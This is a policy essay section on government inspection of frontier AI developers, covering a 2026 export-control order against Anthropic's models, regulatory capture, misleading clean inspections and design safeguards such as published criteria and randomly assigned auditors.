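### The June 2026 action against Anthropic

A government can use its power to inspect a company to harass it. An official could time a visit to embarrass a developer just before it sells shares, copy political messages while looking for logs, or inspect one company every month and never inspect its rival. The best recent evidence on how the United States government uses its discretion over AI companies comes from a case that didn't involve an inspection.

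On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export controls as unprecedented. The letter covered access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't easily tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

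In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without the technique. In a letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed certain listed organisations to use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted all the controls on 30 June.

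In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee, saying it rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler also said that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need review by other departments. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI's staff really were under a stop-work order for much of that period, it is unclear who did the evaluation.

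No published standard explains the decision. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to the department to ask what criteria and evidence it had used, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). When the controls ended, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reconsider, according to Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

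Motive is harder to judge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic had sued. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a disliked company. But Anthropic was not the only target. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though Anthropic had been given an order. Even the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is very critical of the president, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

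I think the episode is strong evidence of discretion without published standards, but only weak evidence of a vendetta. The lack of standards is a problem in itself, because nobody outside the government can rule out a vendetta. It also gives officials leverage. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the supposedly voluntary process. The Center for American Progress adds that the government could secretly give one political party early access to a model and refuse the other.

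State regulators have faced similar accusations. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the gun-rights group to pursue its claim that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it, partly by hinting that she would treat them leniently if they did. The Court did not decide whether the claim was true. New York's office for frontier AI will be part of the same department.

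The June action shows that withholding powers of entry does not prevent abuse, since the government used another power instead. A proper inspection might have made the decision fairer. Anthropic and the government disagreed on a factual question, how serious the bypass was, and officials who had examined Fable's safeguards under published rules would have had findings to show Congress or a judge. But powers of entry would also give an unfair official more ways to abuse their position, so a law that creates them needs stronger limits than export control law had in June.

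### Rules that suit the largest companies

Some critics think large developers ask for regulation to keep competitors out. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, reports that OpenAI's lobbyists have backed provisions of the FRONTIER Act, and that Vice President Vance said in September that it was uncomfortable to see frontier companies asking for the rules. The newsletter argues that a company with $5 billion in revenue can keep an assessor on retainer and wait out a delay, while a lab of 12 engineers cannot.

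According to the same newsletter, however, the bill's strictest duties would not apply to that laboratory. Only a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing assessment by a licensed private body. A duty limited to the largest companies mainly burdens them rather than keeping others out of the market.

The objection is stronger for growing companies. Khan describes audits and evaluations before release as a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets when it reaches the frontier. Under the FRONTIER Act, a second group of large developers would need annual audits and would compete with the largest developers for the same few auditors. If each audit takes three months and only four qualified teams exist, they can complete 16 a year, so a seventeenth company would have to wait. A public inspectorate avoids this problem if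 it must visit within a fixed time and charges fees in proportion to revenue. Lawmakers could also give a company a year to prepare after it crosses the threshold.

Large developers can also influence what inspectors look for. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop some of its testing methods with the companies it tests. That may be unavoidable at first, because the companies know the most, but it could produce tests that fit the habits of existing developers and penalise a newcomer with a safer but unfamiliar approach. A rule that benefits a company may still be right, but the benefit is a good reason to have someone else write the details.

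### When a clean visit misleads the public

In August 2012 an auditing firm certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under an international standard that covers workers' safety. Three weeks later the factory burned down, and more than 250 people died, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked doors. The certificate was worse than having none, because it gave buyers a reason to stop asking questions.

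Even an honest inspection says less than people may assume. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer has a serious gap in its monitoring, and that inspectors find such a gap half the time. If they find nothing, the chance that a gap exists falls to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%

That is a real improvement, but a newspaper might report it as proof that nothing is wrong. If inspectors found such gaps 90% of the time, the figure would be about 4%. Nobody knows the true detection rate at an AI developer. A small team could estimate it by planting harmless faults before some visits and counting how many the inspectors find.

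Inspections could give the public false assurance, but without them the public relies on the companies' own assurances, which are probably more misleading. The risk is therefore mainly a reason for officials to report their findings carefully. They should state which systems they examined, how large their samples were and what they left out, and should not award a pass. They should also date each finding prominently, since a test of monitoring in April may reveal little about a system that engineers changed in May.

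Keeping inspection results secret has a drawback, as banking shows. American banks may not publish their supervisory ratings, which stops them from advertising good ones. But the same secrecy kept depositors from learning about Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings before it failed.

### Designs that lower the costs

| Design | Costs it lowers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Leaked secrets, staff time, searches for unrelated wrongdoing | Faults outside the scope |
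| Published criteria | Political abuse, uncertainty | Some flexibility; companies may aim only at the criteria |
| Judicial review | Political abuse | Speed, unless courts hear urgent cases within days |
| Reports to the legislature | Political abuse, false assurance | Some confidentiality |
| Licensed private inspectors | Hiring problems, direct political control | Independence from the companies, and the authority to give orders |

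Published criteria would have made the most difference in June. A regulator can publish its grounds for inspecting a company or issuing an order without revealing when it will visit or what it will sample, so the company still can't prepare. The criteria should cover lifting a restriction as well as imposing one, because a company that doesn't know what would satisfy officials has to keep offering concessions.

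Judges can review a routine inspection when officials apply for a warrant. Orders to stop work need quick review, because a developer that wins its case a year later may have missed the model's entire commercial life. A reasonable rule would let an emergency order take effect immediately but expire after, say, 14 days unless officials persuaded a judge to extend it.

Reports to the legislature work best when a lottery decides some of the visits. Suppose a regulator assigns 12 visits a year by lottery among five developers. The chance that a particular company is drawn eight times or more is less than one in a thousand, so a committee that saw such a pattern would have good reason to ask for the record of the draw. The regulator could also give the committee a confidential list of the visits not chosen by lottery, with the reason for each. These measures don't help much if the majority in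 the legislature approves of the abuse, so judicial review is still necessary.

Private inspectors are the most disputed option. Stein and colleagues suggest asking first how critical an audit is, and then who can do it efficiently. They would involve public bodies directly in tests that need sensitive access to a model's inner workings, and leave most governance and security checks to private auditors under public oversight. In the industries they studied, public bodies tended to do more when risks were high and the market was concentrated, as is the case in frontier AI. Khan likewise thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private market that doesn't exist yet, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

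How private auditors are chosen and paid matters a great deal. In an earlier trial in Gujarat, published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared auditors hired by the plants they inspected with auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most, but it suggests that private auditors can be honest if the company has no say in the inspection.

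Private inspection is also open to political pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license the assessors, so an assessor might fear losing its licence if it displeased the department. The Government Accountability Office would review the assessor market every year, which would help to expose problems, but it could not reverse a decision. A board whose members the president cannot easily dismiss would be a safer choice to handle licensing, although the Supreme Court has become increasingly sceptical of such protections. Government officials could then choose which systems to inspect and issue any orders, borrowing specialists from the licensed assessors for the technical work.
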